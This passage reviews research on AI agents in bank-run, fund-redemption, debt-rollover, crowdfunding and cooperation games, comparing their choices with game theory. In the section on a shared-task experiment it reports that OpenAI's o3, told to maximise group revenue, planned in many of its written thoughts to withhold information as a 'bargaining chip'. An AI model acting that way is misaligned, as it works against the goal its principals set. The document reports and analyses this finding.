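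The models in the trading experiment went further and completely ignored what others did. If every depositor in a sound bank did the same, nobody would run. But if the other depositors were running, a single agent that ignored them would leave its money in the bank and lose it.

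## AI investors deciding whether to leave a fund

Investors in a fund, like depositors in a bank, can lose money simply because others leave. *Ex Machina* (2026), a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts AI agents in this position and compares their choices with the predictions of global games. It therefore tests the theory of panics more directly than the trading experiment does.

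### Why leaving a fund hurts those who stay

A mutual fund invests its shareholders' money and lets them redeem (cash in) their shares on any trading day. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010), in *Payoff complementarities and financial fragility*, explain how these redemptions can lead to a run. Investors who leave receive that day's closing price, but the fund often sells assets to cover the payments only afterwards, so those who stay bear the cost of selling.

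Their data on US equity funds from 1995 to 2005 fit this account. Bad results drove out more money when a fund's assets were hard to sell. The pattern disappeared in funds owned mostly by large investors, who each hold so much of the fund that they worry less about what others do. Goldstein, Jiang and Ng (2017) found that investors in corporate bond funds also reacted more strongly to bad results when the assets were harder to sell.

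The game in *Ex Machina* is a simplified version of this situation. Fifty investors each hold one share. Twenty of them are passive and never redeem, while the other 30 decide simultaneously whether to redeem or stay. An investor who redeems gets 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay her, because quick sales are costly. The fundamentals, θ, lie between 0 and 1, and whatever remains in the fund grows by a factor of 2θ. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays gets

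2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

If nobody else redeems, staying pays 2θ, so redeeming is always best when θ is below 0.5. If the other 29 active investors all redeem, the fraction in the formula falls to about 0.65, and staying is still better when θ is above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77). Between these bounds there are two equilibria, one in which all active investors redeem and one in which all stay.

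At θ = 0.55, for example, each investor gets 1.10 if everyone stays, and staying is better if at most 13 others redeem. If all 30 active investors redeem, they get 1 each, and the 20 passive investors get about 0.69 each.

When investors see only private signals of θ, the theory predicts a single cutoff, for the same reason as in the currency attack. An investor at the cutoff treats all numbers of other redemptions, from 0 to 29, as equally likely. The fraction in the formula averages about 0.874 over those 30 cases, so the cutoff is 1 / (2 × 0.874), or about 0.57. The panic region runs from 0.5 to 0.57.

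### A learner and a reasoner

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor. The first kind uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each learner keeps a table of estimates of what redeeming and staying are worth at each of 75 levels of θ. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random in order to explore. It then updates the estimate for the action it took:

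new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff received

The learners have no information about the payoff formula or each other. Anand and colleagues trained them for 500,000 episodes and repeated the whole training 25 times. At first the learners chose entirely at random, but by the end they did so less than 1% of the time.

The second kind of investor is a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anand and colleagues sent it a separate request for each of the 30 investors. The prompt gave the payoff formula and the numbers, told the model to maximise its return, and asked for one word, "redeem" or "stay". The investors couldn't talk to each other and had no history to consult. Anand and colleagues ran three rounds.

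When only one investor could redeem, both kinds switched from redeeming to staying at around θ = 0.5, as they should. The table shows the results with 30 investors.

| What investors face | Theory | Q-learners | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is known | Two equilibria between 0.5 and 0.76 | All switch at about 0.56 | Investors split between the bounds |
| θ is known, and the fund may default | No change | Switch at roughly 0.85 | Almost no change |
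| Private signals, off by up to 0.01 | Sharp switch at about 0.57 | Close to the theory | Close to the theory |
| Private signals, off by up to 0.05 | Gradual switch around 0.57 | More redemptions than predicted | Close to the theory |

### Thirty copies with different beliefs

When θ was known, the learners settled on the cutoff that is best for an investor who expects each of the others to stay or redeem with equal probability. This may be because the other learners were choosing at random early in training. When θ was between 0.5 and 0.56, they all redeemed, although all of them would have earned more by staying. This meets the full definition of a panic, even though the agents had no emotions and did not know that other investors existed.

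The language-model investors always redeemed when θ was below the lower bound and always stayed in the fund when it was above the upper bound. Between the bounds, only some redeemed, and fewer did so as θ rose. To find out why, Anand and colleagues had a second language model read the investors' written reasoning and identify what each investor believed about the others.

At θ = 0.55, some investors stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. A second group redeemed because they expected everyone to play safe, and a third redeemed because they thought the others were equally likely to stay or redeem. A fourth group formed no belief about the others and redeemed to guarantee themselves 1. The first three groups chose correctly given their beliefs, and the fourth read the payoffs correctly. But the investors' beliefs contradicted each other, so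 they ended up in neither equilibrium. This was the same kind of coordination failure as when Ann stays and Ben leaves.

Anand and colleagues told the second model what each investor had decided, asked it for the one belief behind that decision, and supplied a list of standard categories. This probably made the investors' beliefs appear to match their choices more closely than they did. The written reasoning may also not reflect how the model reached its answer. The investors' decisions still show directly that they disagreed.

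This disagreement weakens the argument that exact copies can coordinate because they are sure to choose alike. The 30 copies of one model received identical prompts and still chose differently, even with the randomness setting at zero. Anand and colleagues attribute this to tiny numerical variations between requests, which can switch the model from one line of reasoning to another when several seem equally good. Nobody told the investors that the others were copies, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing this would have helped them coordinate.

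When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds from the prompt and called the options "Action A" and "Action B", fewer investors redeemed and more of them expected the others to stay. Describing the fund in ordinary language, without equations, made no significant difference.

Anand and colleagues suggest that talk of money makes the model cautious because its developers trained it on human feedback. That is hard to reconcile with their other results, because a cautious investor should also have redeemed more often when the fund might default, and the language model did not. Another possibility is that the model associates words such as "fund" and "redeem" with stories about runs.

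### The hot stove effect

In the treatment with default risk, θ is the probability that the fund succeeds. If nobody redeems, an investor who stays gets 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing. Her average payoff is still 2θ, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before.

In its reasoning, the language model estimated how many other investors would have to redeem before staying became the worse choice, and these estimates were almost exactly right. At θ = 0.55 the average estimate was 13.6, against a correct value of 13.3, and at most other levels of θ there was no error.

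The learners did much worse, redeeming until θ reached roughly 0.85, well into the range where staying is best whatever anyone else does. Anand and colleagues explain this with the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March (2001) described in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. A learner that overestimates an option keeps trying it and discovers the mistake, but one that underestimates it stops trying it and may never find out.

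Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying is then worth 1.6 on average, and redeeming is worth 1. Each default cuts a learner's estimate for staying by a tenth, so five defaults in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94. The learner then starts to redeem and gets no more information about staying, so it can correct the mistake only through an occasional random choice.

The chance that any five episodes all end in default is only 1 in 3,125. But each level of θ comes up about 6,700 times during training, so such a streak is quite likely at some point. At θ = 0.9, it would take six defaults in a row, a one-in-a-million chance. This fits the results, in which the learners switched from redeeming to staying somewhere between those two levels.

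More training did not fix the problem. At θ = 0.8, the learners first learned that staying was better, then drifted back towards redeeming. Those that gave more weight to recent payoffs drifted back sooner, while the slowest learners were still staying when training ended. Anand and colleagues think that with enough training the learners would redeem at every θ below 1.

Reducing the loss from a default helped. When investors got 0.75 instead of nothing in a default, and the average return stayed the same, the learners switched to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower and no longer redeemed where staying was always best. In another version, redemption was also risky because the fund could run out of money while paying those who left, and all the investors were active. This made things worse, and the learners redeemed until θ was about 0.95. A mass redemption left investors who stayed with nothing,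 while those who redeemed still had a chance of being near the front of the queue.

Anand and colleagues call the learners' behaviour a "lose-lose" equilibrium in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) and "a rational adaptation" in slides for a 2025 talk on *Ex Machina*. Above θ = 0.76, it is neither an equilibrium nor a panic in the sense used here, because any learner would earn more on average by staying, even if all the others redeemed. A June 2025 draft of *Ex Machina* reports that a single learner made a similar mistake when there were no other active investors.

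A better case for calling it rational comes from Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, which shows that most Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs correctly, also underestimate an option's value if they try it less often when it looks bad. But the Q-learners had plenty of experience and kept overwriting it. The 22 most recent payoffs from an action determine 90% of its estimated value. Giving each new payoff less weight would reduce the error, though Denrell and March warn that slower learning also makes it harder to abandon an option that really is bad.

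The result therefore supports the weaker form of the emotion explanation, in which many runs come from error and better reasoning can prevent them. The language model did not make this error and never redeemed when θ was above 0.76.

### Following the theory into the panic region

With private signals, the language model's investors stopped disagreeing. They switched from redeeming to staying around the predicted cutoff of 0.57, whether the signals could be off by up to 0.01 or 0.05. In the round that Anand and colleagues examined closely, θ was 0.55 and the signals could be off by up to 0.05. All 30 investors expected the others to follow a threshold strategy. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, depending on their signals. The formula predicts an average of 21 or 22 redemptions in this case, so 16 is rather low, though the signals they happened to receive may explain this.

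Anand and colleagues present private signals as a possible remedy for the model's unpredictability. The signals work above the cutoff, where investors who had been split now all stay. Between 0.5 and 0.57, however, the investors all redeem. Suppose again that θ is 0.55, but that signals are off by at most 0.01. Every investor then knows that θ is at least 0.53 and that they would each get at least 1.06 if they all stayed. The theory still predicts that all 30 will redeem and get 1 each, and the language model's decisions closely matched the theory at this precision.

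This is strong evidence against the reasoning version of the claim. The investors had nearly exact information, understood the payoffs and correctly predicted how the others would decide, which led them to redeem. When θ was known, the same model was less predictable, but some of its investors stayed in the fund in the panic region.

The cost to the active investors was modest. Even just below the cutoff, they would have got only about 1.14 each if everyone had stayed. The passive investors had more to lose, since a full run at the cutoff would leave them with about 0.71.

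AI investors that match the theory may not do better than people. Over-optimism helped Szkup and Trevino's participants when signals were very precise, and investors who reasoned like the language model would lack it. But nobody has compared people and the language model in the same game, and *Ex Machina* has no human participants, so it can't show whether AI investors would run more or less often than people.

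The results also complicate the advice that Kazinnik, one of the paper's authors, gave in the interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. She recommended giving language models clear and precise information, because vague or conflicting inputs lead them to form different expectations. But in the experiment, the investors disagreed when they all knew θ exactly and agreed when each had a slightly different estimate. They needed a reason to expect particular behaviour from each other, which exact knowledge of θ did not provide.

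It is unclear how well this agreement would hold outside the experiment. The prompt with private signals described how θ and the errors arise, much as a textbook on global games would, and some of the investors explicitly recognised the problem as a global game. Anand and colleagues argue that the model was not just retrieving a known solution, because its investors disagreed when θ was known. That argument doesn't apply to the private-signal treatment, where all the investors took the textbook approach. The tests with reworded prompts covered only the game with known θ. Anand and colleagues expect more varied beliefs if the prompt leaves out how the signals work, as a real news report or set of accounts would.

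### Assets that are harder to sell

The theory predicts more panic when selling assets is more costly. Anand and colleagues tested this by varying the extra amount the fund must sell to raise 1. This amount is 0.25 in the main experiment. Their formulas give the following bounds and cutoffs.

| Extra assets sold to raise 1 | Redeeming always best below | Predicted cutoff | Staying always best above |
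|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The panic region is about eight times as wide at the highest selling cost as at the lowest. Anand and colleagues measured fragility as the average share of investors who redeemed when θ was above 0.5, where ideally nobody would. With private signals, the language model's fragility rose with the selling cost much as the theory predicts. The learners' fragility did too when their signals were precise and the fund couldn't default. When the fund could default, learners with precise signals redeemed at almost every θ, so the selling cost made little difference.

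These costs are high for an ordinary share fund. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that forced trades cost US equity funds about 2.2% on average. With an extra cost of 0.022, the formula gives a cutoff of about 0.506, which leaves almost no panic region. The experiment is more relevant to funds whose assets are much harder to sell. Removing the cost that leaving imposes on those who stay would eliminate the panic region without making any investor more intelligent. Chen and colleagues note that a redemption fee paid into the fund could in theory do this, but many funds chose not to charge one, partly because they compete to offer investors easy withdrawals.

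### Other models and repeated decisions

The main results come from one language model released in 2025, and newer models may form different beliefs. The June 2025 draft instead used two OpenAI models, including o3-mini, which has built-in reasoning. When the selling cost was 0.05 and o3-mini had no information about earlier rounds, all its investors redeemed below about θ = 0.51 and hardly any did above it. That is close to the best possible outcome, but it is also the cutoff the theory predicts. At a cost of 0.35, redemptions began to fall at about θ = 0.60 and varied a good deal before settling near zero above 0.85.

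Anand and colleagues reported in the draft that reasoning generally went with fewer excess redemptions but more variation from round to round. This somewhat supports the claim that more capable models are safer, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differed in other ways.

The DeepSeek investors also decided only once, without seeing what others had done. Real investors can watch money leave a fund and change their minds, and they can learn whether others tend to stay. In the draft, some of the models received a short summary of the previous round, and their redemptions then fell more gradually as θ rose. None of the investors could make binding promises, so the experiments do not test the commitment version of the claim. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) examines language models that repeatedly face a possible run and can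 respond to proposals for preventing it.

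## Language models as depositors, lenders and backers

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren) presents a simulation called FRAIL. It puts seven language models into three multi-round games: a bank run, a debt rollover (a loan that lenders must keep renewing), and a crowdfunding campaign. All three end well if enough participants stay in.

### The three games

In the bank run, 15 depositors each have about 1 unit in a bank. In each of 12 rounds, they can withdraw it or leave it in. Anyone who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in investments, which return 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 in a quick sale. The bank fails if it can't pay a withdrawal, or if its assets at maturity would no longer cover what it owes the remaining depositors.

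With these numbers, the bank can survive eight withdrawals but not nine. If nine depositors leave, they get 1 each, and the other six get about 0.82 each from the quick sale of what is left. All 15 could have had 1.114 each. A depositor who plans to stay to the end therefore needs to be about 61% sure that the bank will survive.

In the rollover, eight lenders have each lent 1 to a borrower with 0.2 in cash and investments that mature between rounds 4 and 7. The loans come due two at a time, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A lender whose loan is due can demand repayment or renew it for one more round at 2% interest. The borrower has to sell investments at 0.7 per unit to repay anyone early, and any two repayments before round 4 make it insolvent.

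In the crowdfunding game, 15 backers can each pledge 1 to a project that needs 14 pledges within nine rounds. A backer gets 1.15 if the project launches and a refund if it doesn't.

In the basic version of each game, participants can't communicate. They see only their own position and the totals from the previous round.

### Most banks failed and most projects launched

Each model played each game five times, with copies of the same model in every role. Without any remedy, 77% of the banks and 83% of the borrowers failed, but only 23% of the projects failed to launch. The table shows how many of the five episodes ended well.

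| Model | Bank survived | Borrower survived | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The refund explains much of the difference between the games. A backer whose project never launches gets the pledge back and loses only the 3% interest per round that the money could have earned elsewhere. A depositor who stays in the bank can gain 11%, but loses about 18% of the deposit if the bank fails.

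Fu and colleagues point out that hesitation also does less damage to a campaign. After the first round, backers had pledged 6.3 units on average and were still holding back 8.7. If depositors had withdrawn 8.7 units, the bank would have failed, but the backers had eight more rounds to pledge. Crowdfunding went better even though it needed 14 of its 15 participants to pledge, while the bank needed only seven depositors to stay.

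A model could be steady in one scenario and not in another. DeepSeek saved all five banks but no borrowers, while Claude Sonnet saved three borrowers but no banks and launched no projects. Five episodes are too few to measure most of these differences. A model that fails five times out of five could still have a true success rate of up to about 43%, so the difference between Claude's three borrowers and GLM's none could be luck. The difference between DeepSeek's five banks and zero borrowers is very probably not luck.

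The results are also weak evidence about mixed groups, because each model played only with copies of itself. DeepSeek's depositors did well by staying because the others stayed too. A single DeepSeek depositor among 14 GPT-5.6 depositors would probably have lost money.

### How much was chance

In FRAIL, each depositor states a probability of withdrawing, from 0 to 100%, and the simulation uses that probability to draw the action at random. A depositor who says 5% every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds. If all 15 did this, about seven would withdraw on average, and the bank would fail in roughly one episode in five, even though none of them ever favoured withdrawing.

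In game theory, an answer of 5% is usually a mistake. The best answer is 0% if staying is worth more and 100% if leaving is worth more. Any answer is equally good only when the two are worth exactly the same to the agent. Fu and colleagues mention a version with direct choices as a further check, but they did not run it.

They ran an easier and a harsher version of the bank run with four of the models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet, GLM and Qwen), which makes it possible to estimate how much chance matters. For 20 episodes without a remedy, the table compares the failures with the rate that a constant 5% would produce.

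| Version | Withdrawals the bank can survive | Failure rate if everyone always says 5% | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher | 3 | 96% | 20 of 20 |
| Main | 8 | 20% | 19 of 20 |
| Easier | 11 | 1% | 17 of 20 |

In the easier version, the bank could lose 11 of its 15 depositors and still pay the rest in full. If each depositor had independently had a 5% chance of leaving, the bank would almost never have failed, but it failed 17 times. The depositors' probability of leaving must have risen well above 5%. In the main version, the average probability they stated rose towards 53%.

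Chance explains even less of the rollover results. Only four lenders make a decision before round 4. If each had a 5% chance of demanding repayment whenever the loan was due, the borrower would fail by then in about one in 20 episodes. In fact, 26 of the 35 borrowers failed by then.

Fu and colleagues deliberately set the numbers near the tipping point, where failure was possible but not certain, so the 77% figure does not estimate how often AI depositors would break a real bank. But failures also occurred in the easier version, where the bank was further from the tipping point.

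Random withdrawals may still have started some of the runs. If all 15 depositors give a 5% chance of withdrawing, there is a 54% chance that at least one leaves in the first round, and the others learn of it before the second round. Similarly, in *Bank runs as coordination failures*, Garratt and Keister (2009) found that runs among human participants were rare when they knew how many depositors would need their money, and frequent when that number was random.

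### What the depositors were trying to do

The instructions limit what FRAIL can show about rational agents. Fu and colleagues asked each model to simulate "the behavior of a single depositor" and gave it the payoffs, but they did not tell it to maximise its return. They also reminded it that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". Withdrawals drain this bank, as they do Diamond's, but carry no information about its investments. A model trained on many accounts of bank runs might interpret these instructions as a request to act like a nervous person.

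The models may have been imitating human fear, so their failures don't refute the emotion version of the claim. These failures are better evidence against the practical inference that replacing depositors with current language models would be enough to prevent a bank run.

People might even have done better. Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011), in *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, had eight groups of ten students play a series of bank-run games. They varied the share of depositors who had to wait for waiting to pay more than withdrawing. When the share was 50% or less, every group settled on waiting. When it was 80% or more, every group settled on a run, and at 70% the outcome varied between groups. FRAIL's bank needs depositors holding only about 43% of deposits to stay, which is within the range where every group of students settled on waiting.

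The comparison is loose, however. The students earned twice as much when everyone waited as when everyone withdrew, so they had far more reason to try waiting. They also played each game ten times, which let a group recover from a bad start, whereas a depositor who leaves FRAIL's bank can't return. And Garratt and Keister found that people withdraw more when they have several chances to do so than when they have one, so 12 rounds might have led people to withdraw too.

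### Three kinds of promise

Fu and colleagues then gave the agents ways to bind themselves. The simulation enforced every promise, and nobody could lie about how much others had promised. In the bank run, the three remedies worked as follows:

- **Paid commitments.** The bank offers chosen depositors a bonus for staying. A depositor who accepts can't leave before the agreed time, and the bank pays the bonus only if it survives.
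- **Unpaid agreements.** The bank asks depositors to promise to stay, without a bonus. Those who sign can see the total promised, and can leave after giving one round's notice.
- **Coalitions.** Depositors form a group of their own. Members can see who has joined and how much they hold, and can vote to announce the total to outsiders. Leaving takes three rounds, and nobody who leaves can rejoin.

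The lenders and backers had equivalent options. The table shows how many of 35 episodes ended well.

| | No remedy | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survived | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Borrower survived | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Project launched | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Agreements and coalitions look equally good here, but their results differed in the harsher versions. Coalitions saved 15 of 20 banks, compared with 6 for agreements, but only 5 of 20 borrowers, compared with 16 for agreements. A remedy that works for one kind of institution may therefore do little for another.

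### Why early promises mattered more than payment

A depositor's promise to stay also protects other depositors. FRAIL's bank fails only if more than 8.48 of its 15 units leave, so once depositors have locked in more than 6.52 units, the bank will survive even if everyone else withdraws. As long as those promises hold, each of the other depositors does best by staying, whatever she expects the rest to do. Coalition members locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round, just below that threshold.

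Promises below that level can also make a run less likely. One Claude Sonnet depositor that had not signed an agreement cited the 5.6 units others had promised and estimated its own chance of withdrawing at 5%. In the bank runs with a remedy, 58% of the banks survived when the fewest depositors committed in the first three rounds, compared with 91% when the most did. Some of this gap is probably due to differences between the models, since those that tend to stay are also more likely to promise.

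Timing mattered even more in the rollover game, where most borrowers failed before round 4. In the crowdfunding game, successful projects launched after an average of 3.4 rounds without a remedy and 1.3 rounds with a coalition.

Paid commitments spread more slowly, with an average of 30% of participants committing in the first two rounds, against 57% with agreements and 60% with coalitions. One reason is that a promised bonus is a debt, which weakens the bank it is meant to protect. If the bank promises 0.1 each to five depositors, it can survive only six withdrawals instead of eight, while ten depositors are still free to withdraw. Fu and colleagues report that the models running the banks made few offers.

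The researchers conclude that communication matters more than payment, but the experiment can't establish this because the remedies also differ in who proposes the promise, how easily someone can leave and what each participant can see. Payment was also the only remedy that got Claude Sonnet's backers to launch their projects, and it did so in all five episodes.

### Agents that could commit and still ran

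The remedies are the closest test so far of the commitment version of the claim, which predicts that agents able to bind themselves will not panic. Results from most of the models support this prediction. Across the three remedies, the five models other than GPT-5.6 saved the bank or the borrower in 120 of 150 episodes. The two GPT-5.6 models had the same enforceable promises and reliable information, but saved the bank or the borrower in only 10 of 60.

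Part of the explanation may be that making the promise is also risky. If a depositor joins a coalition that stays small, she can't leave quickly when the bank starts to fail. So she has to guess how many others will join, much as she previously had to guess how many would stay. An agreement with one round's notice reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

A promise that took effect only after enough others had made it would avoid the problem. A depositor could safely make this promise, because it would bind her only if the bank was already secure. None of the bank-run remedies worked this way. The crowdfunding game comes closer, because a project takes the backers' money only if pledges reach 14.

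However, the poor results for GPT-5.6 may not be stable. With coalitions, Terra lost all five banks in the main version but saved three of five in the harsher one. With paid commitments or agreements, it saved two of five in the main version and all five in the harsher one. A weaker bank should not be easier to save, so either five episodes are too few to give a reliable result or the model responds unpredictably to small changes in the numbers.

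### Depositors who read each other's posts

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, let simulated depositors say anything to one another, whereas FRAIL's could share only facts that the simulation had certified. They simulated three banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a regional bank, with 50 depositors each. GPT-4.1 mini played every depositor. In each round it saw the bank's cash, investments and deposits, a default probability for the bank, the share of depositors who had just withdrawn, and posts by the depositor's contacts. It then decided whether to withdraw everything or stay, and could write a post of its own.

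Rajan and Ruaño based the network on March 2023 tweets about Silicon Valley Bank, so a few well-connected depositors reached most of the others. They also linked the banks through shared depositors and had bad news about Silicon Valley Bank raise the perceived risk of the other two.

In the main run, Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits, First Republic failed after losing 40%, and the regional bank lost only 6% and survived. This matches the order of events in 2023, but the simulation's design determined much of it. A script made Silicon Valley Bank's default probability drift upwards and then jump, and the bank failed even with the links between banks switched off. The simulated regulator closed it once it had lost a quarter of its deposits, while the regional bank could lose 40% before being closed. Because the first run began with bad news, the simulation can't show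 whether these depositors would have run on a bank they knew to be sound.

It is more informative about how a run spreads. Rajan and Ruaño switched the links on and off, with 20 runs of each combination.

| Links switched on | First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Spillover of bad news | 5% |
| Network of contacts | 5% |
| Shared depositors | 20% |
| Shared depositors and network | 65% |
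| All three | 85% |

Shared depositors carried alarm from one bank to the other, and the network spread it among people who had no money in the first bank. Together, they had a much larger effect than their separate effects would suggest. Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point at a spillover rate of about 0.10, above which First Republic usually failed. That threshold can't hold everywhere, because with both shared depositors and the network, the bank failed in 65% of runs with no spillover.

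The language model seems to have contributed little to these results. Its instructions listed reasons for withdrawing, including worried contacts and heavy withdrawals in the previous round, so a model that withdrew with the crowd was partly following its instructions. Rajan and Ruaño found the same pattern when they replaced the model with a simple formula that weighed the same information. Their detailed results for language-model depositors also come from a single random seed, meaning one draw of all the chance events.

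Rajan and Ruaño report that 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 35% of insured ones. The 81% figure is hard to interpret because 93% of Silicon Valley Bank's simulated depositors were uninsured, yet only 30% of its deposits left the bank. The figure may include requests that the bank never processed, since it could pay out at most 10% of its deposits in a round.

Communication helped the depositors in FRAIL but hurt those in this simulation, although the two simulations differ in too many other ways to compare directly. A reassuring post doesn't commit anyone to keeping their money in the bank, while a contact's alarm is a reason to withdraw even if it is mistaken. Depositors can, however, subtract a certified total of locked deposits from what the bank stands to lose.

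## Stag hunts and shared tasks played by models of different ability

Many experiments that compare how well language models cooperate use two kinds of game that people often confuse. In social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish rational agent defects (refuses to cooperate) whatever the others do, while in coordination games, such as the stag hunt, it cooperates if it is confident enough that the others will. Only coordination games produce panics, because an agent in a social dilemma doesn't defect to protect itself from what others might do. Even if stronger models defect more in social dilemmas, they wouldn't necessarily be quicker to run on a bank.

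### When helping costs nothing

The task in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* belongs to neither group, because an agent gives up nothing and takes no risk by helping. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information. The pieces start out divided among the agents, and a public directory lists who holds each one. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, but only the agent that completes a task earns the $10,000 for it. All the agents are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completes about 204 tasks by always requesting the pieces it needs, always sending the pieces requested of it and submitting immediately.

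The researchers had a program take over one side of the exchange to separate unwillingness from inability. If a model did badly when the program made all the requests, the model was probably failing to answer them. If it did badly when the program answered all the requests, the model was probably failing to ask for what it needed or to submit its work. The table shows output as a share of the 204 tasks.

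| Model | No automation | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 completed only a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. It did almost perfectly when the program answered its requests, so it was able to do the tasks. In 39% of its written thoughts, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote anything like this.

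The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is weaker. Without automation, it answered 95% of the requests it received. Its output fell to 17% only when the program sent the requests, so it may have struggled to handle so many.

A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Telling the models the best procedure (ask for everything you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. Neither change made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, which were already doing well.

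Across the eight models, the correlation between output and ability was only 0.16, with ability measured by a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment shows that a stronger model can be much less helpful than a weaker one, but not that this is usual.

### Reasoning models and social dilemmas

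Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a social dilemma in which seven copies of a model each receive 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds and choose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60% and is split equally among everyone in it, so when all seven take part, an agent gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes. Agents can also join a group whose members may pay to reward or punish each other.

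Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4. However, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, averaging 12.6 tokens at its highest reasoning setting and 9.3 at its lowest. It earned less at the highest setting, probably because its agents punished each other more.

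The prompts didn't give the models a goal, so neither contributing nor free-riding was a mistake. In the basic game, a selfish rational agent contributes nothing. The o1 models came closer to this than Llama and GPT-4o did. That matters for safety, but it doesn't show that the o1 models would abandon a stag hunt.

Later results on cooperation are more mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time, and its smaller ones about 40%. Cooperation was more closely associated with a model's developer than with its size, generation or reasoning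 ability.

A model can also cooperate over several rounds for selfish reasons. In a ten-round game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the first nine rounds but never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In single rounds, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then added ways to make cooperation worthwhile:

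| What the players could use | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Reputations, with a new partner each round | 23–32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts to pay each other for certain actions | 80% |

The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them. The stronger models generally gained more from the same tools, which supports the commitment version of the claim. With a mediator, Gemini 3 Flash got 87% of the possible gain when it reasoned, while GPT-4o got 24%. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, cooperation under contracts, mediation and repetition became almost complete.

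Such competition between models can also make groups fail more often. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines a game in which a group must raise a target sum to avoid a likely loss. When the population was a single group and selection favoured the highest-earning models, the model that contributed least won. At a 90% risk of loss, groups then met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the models were chosen at random. In larger populations, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured a model whose copies did as well as possible together.

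Repeating a dilemma also makes it more like a stag hunt. If two agents will probably meet again, each can do well by cooperating if it expects the other to reciprocate, but it is also an equilibrium for both to always defect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven models play four repeated dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Cooperation fell as memory grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped from 92% with two rounds of memory to 21% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more throughout.

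A longer memory makes agents more capable, but it often left them worse off in the same game. Reasoning before each choice often deepened the decline. The researchers link the decline to agents focusing on past defections instead of future rounds. Training a small model on examples of forward-looking reasoning largely reversed the decline, so the problem seems to be poor reasoning rather than too much rationality.

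### One word before the hunt

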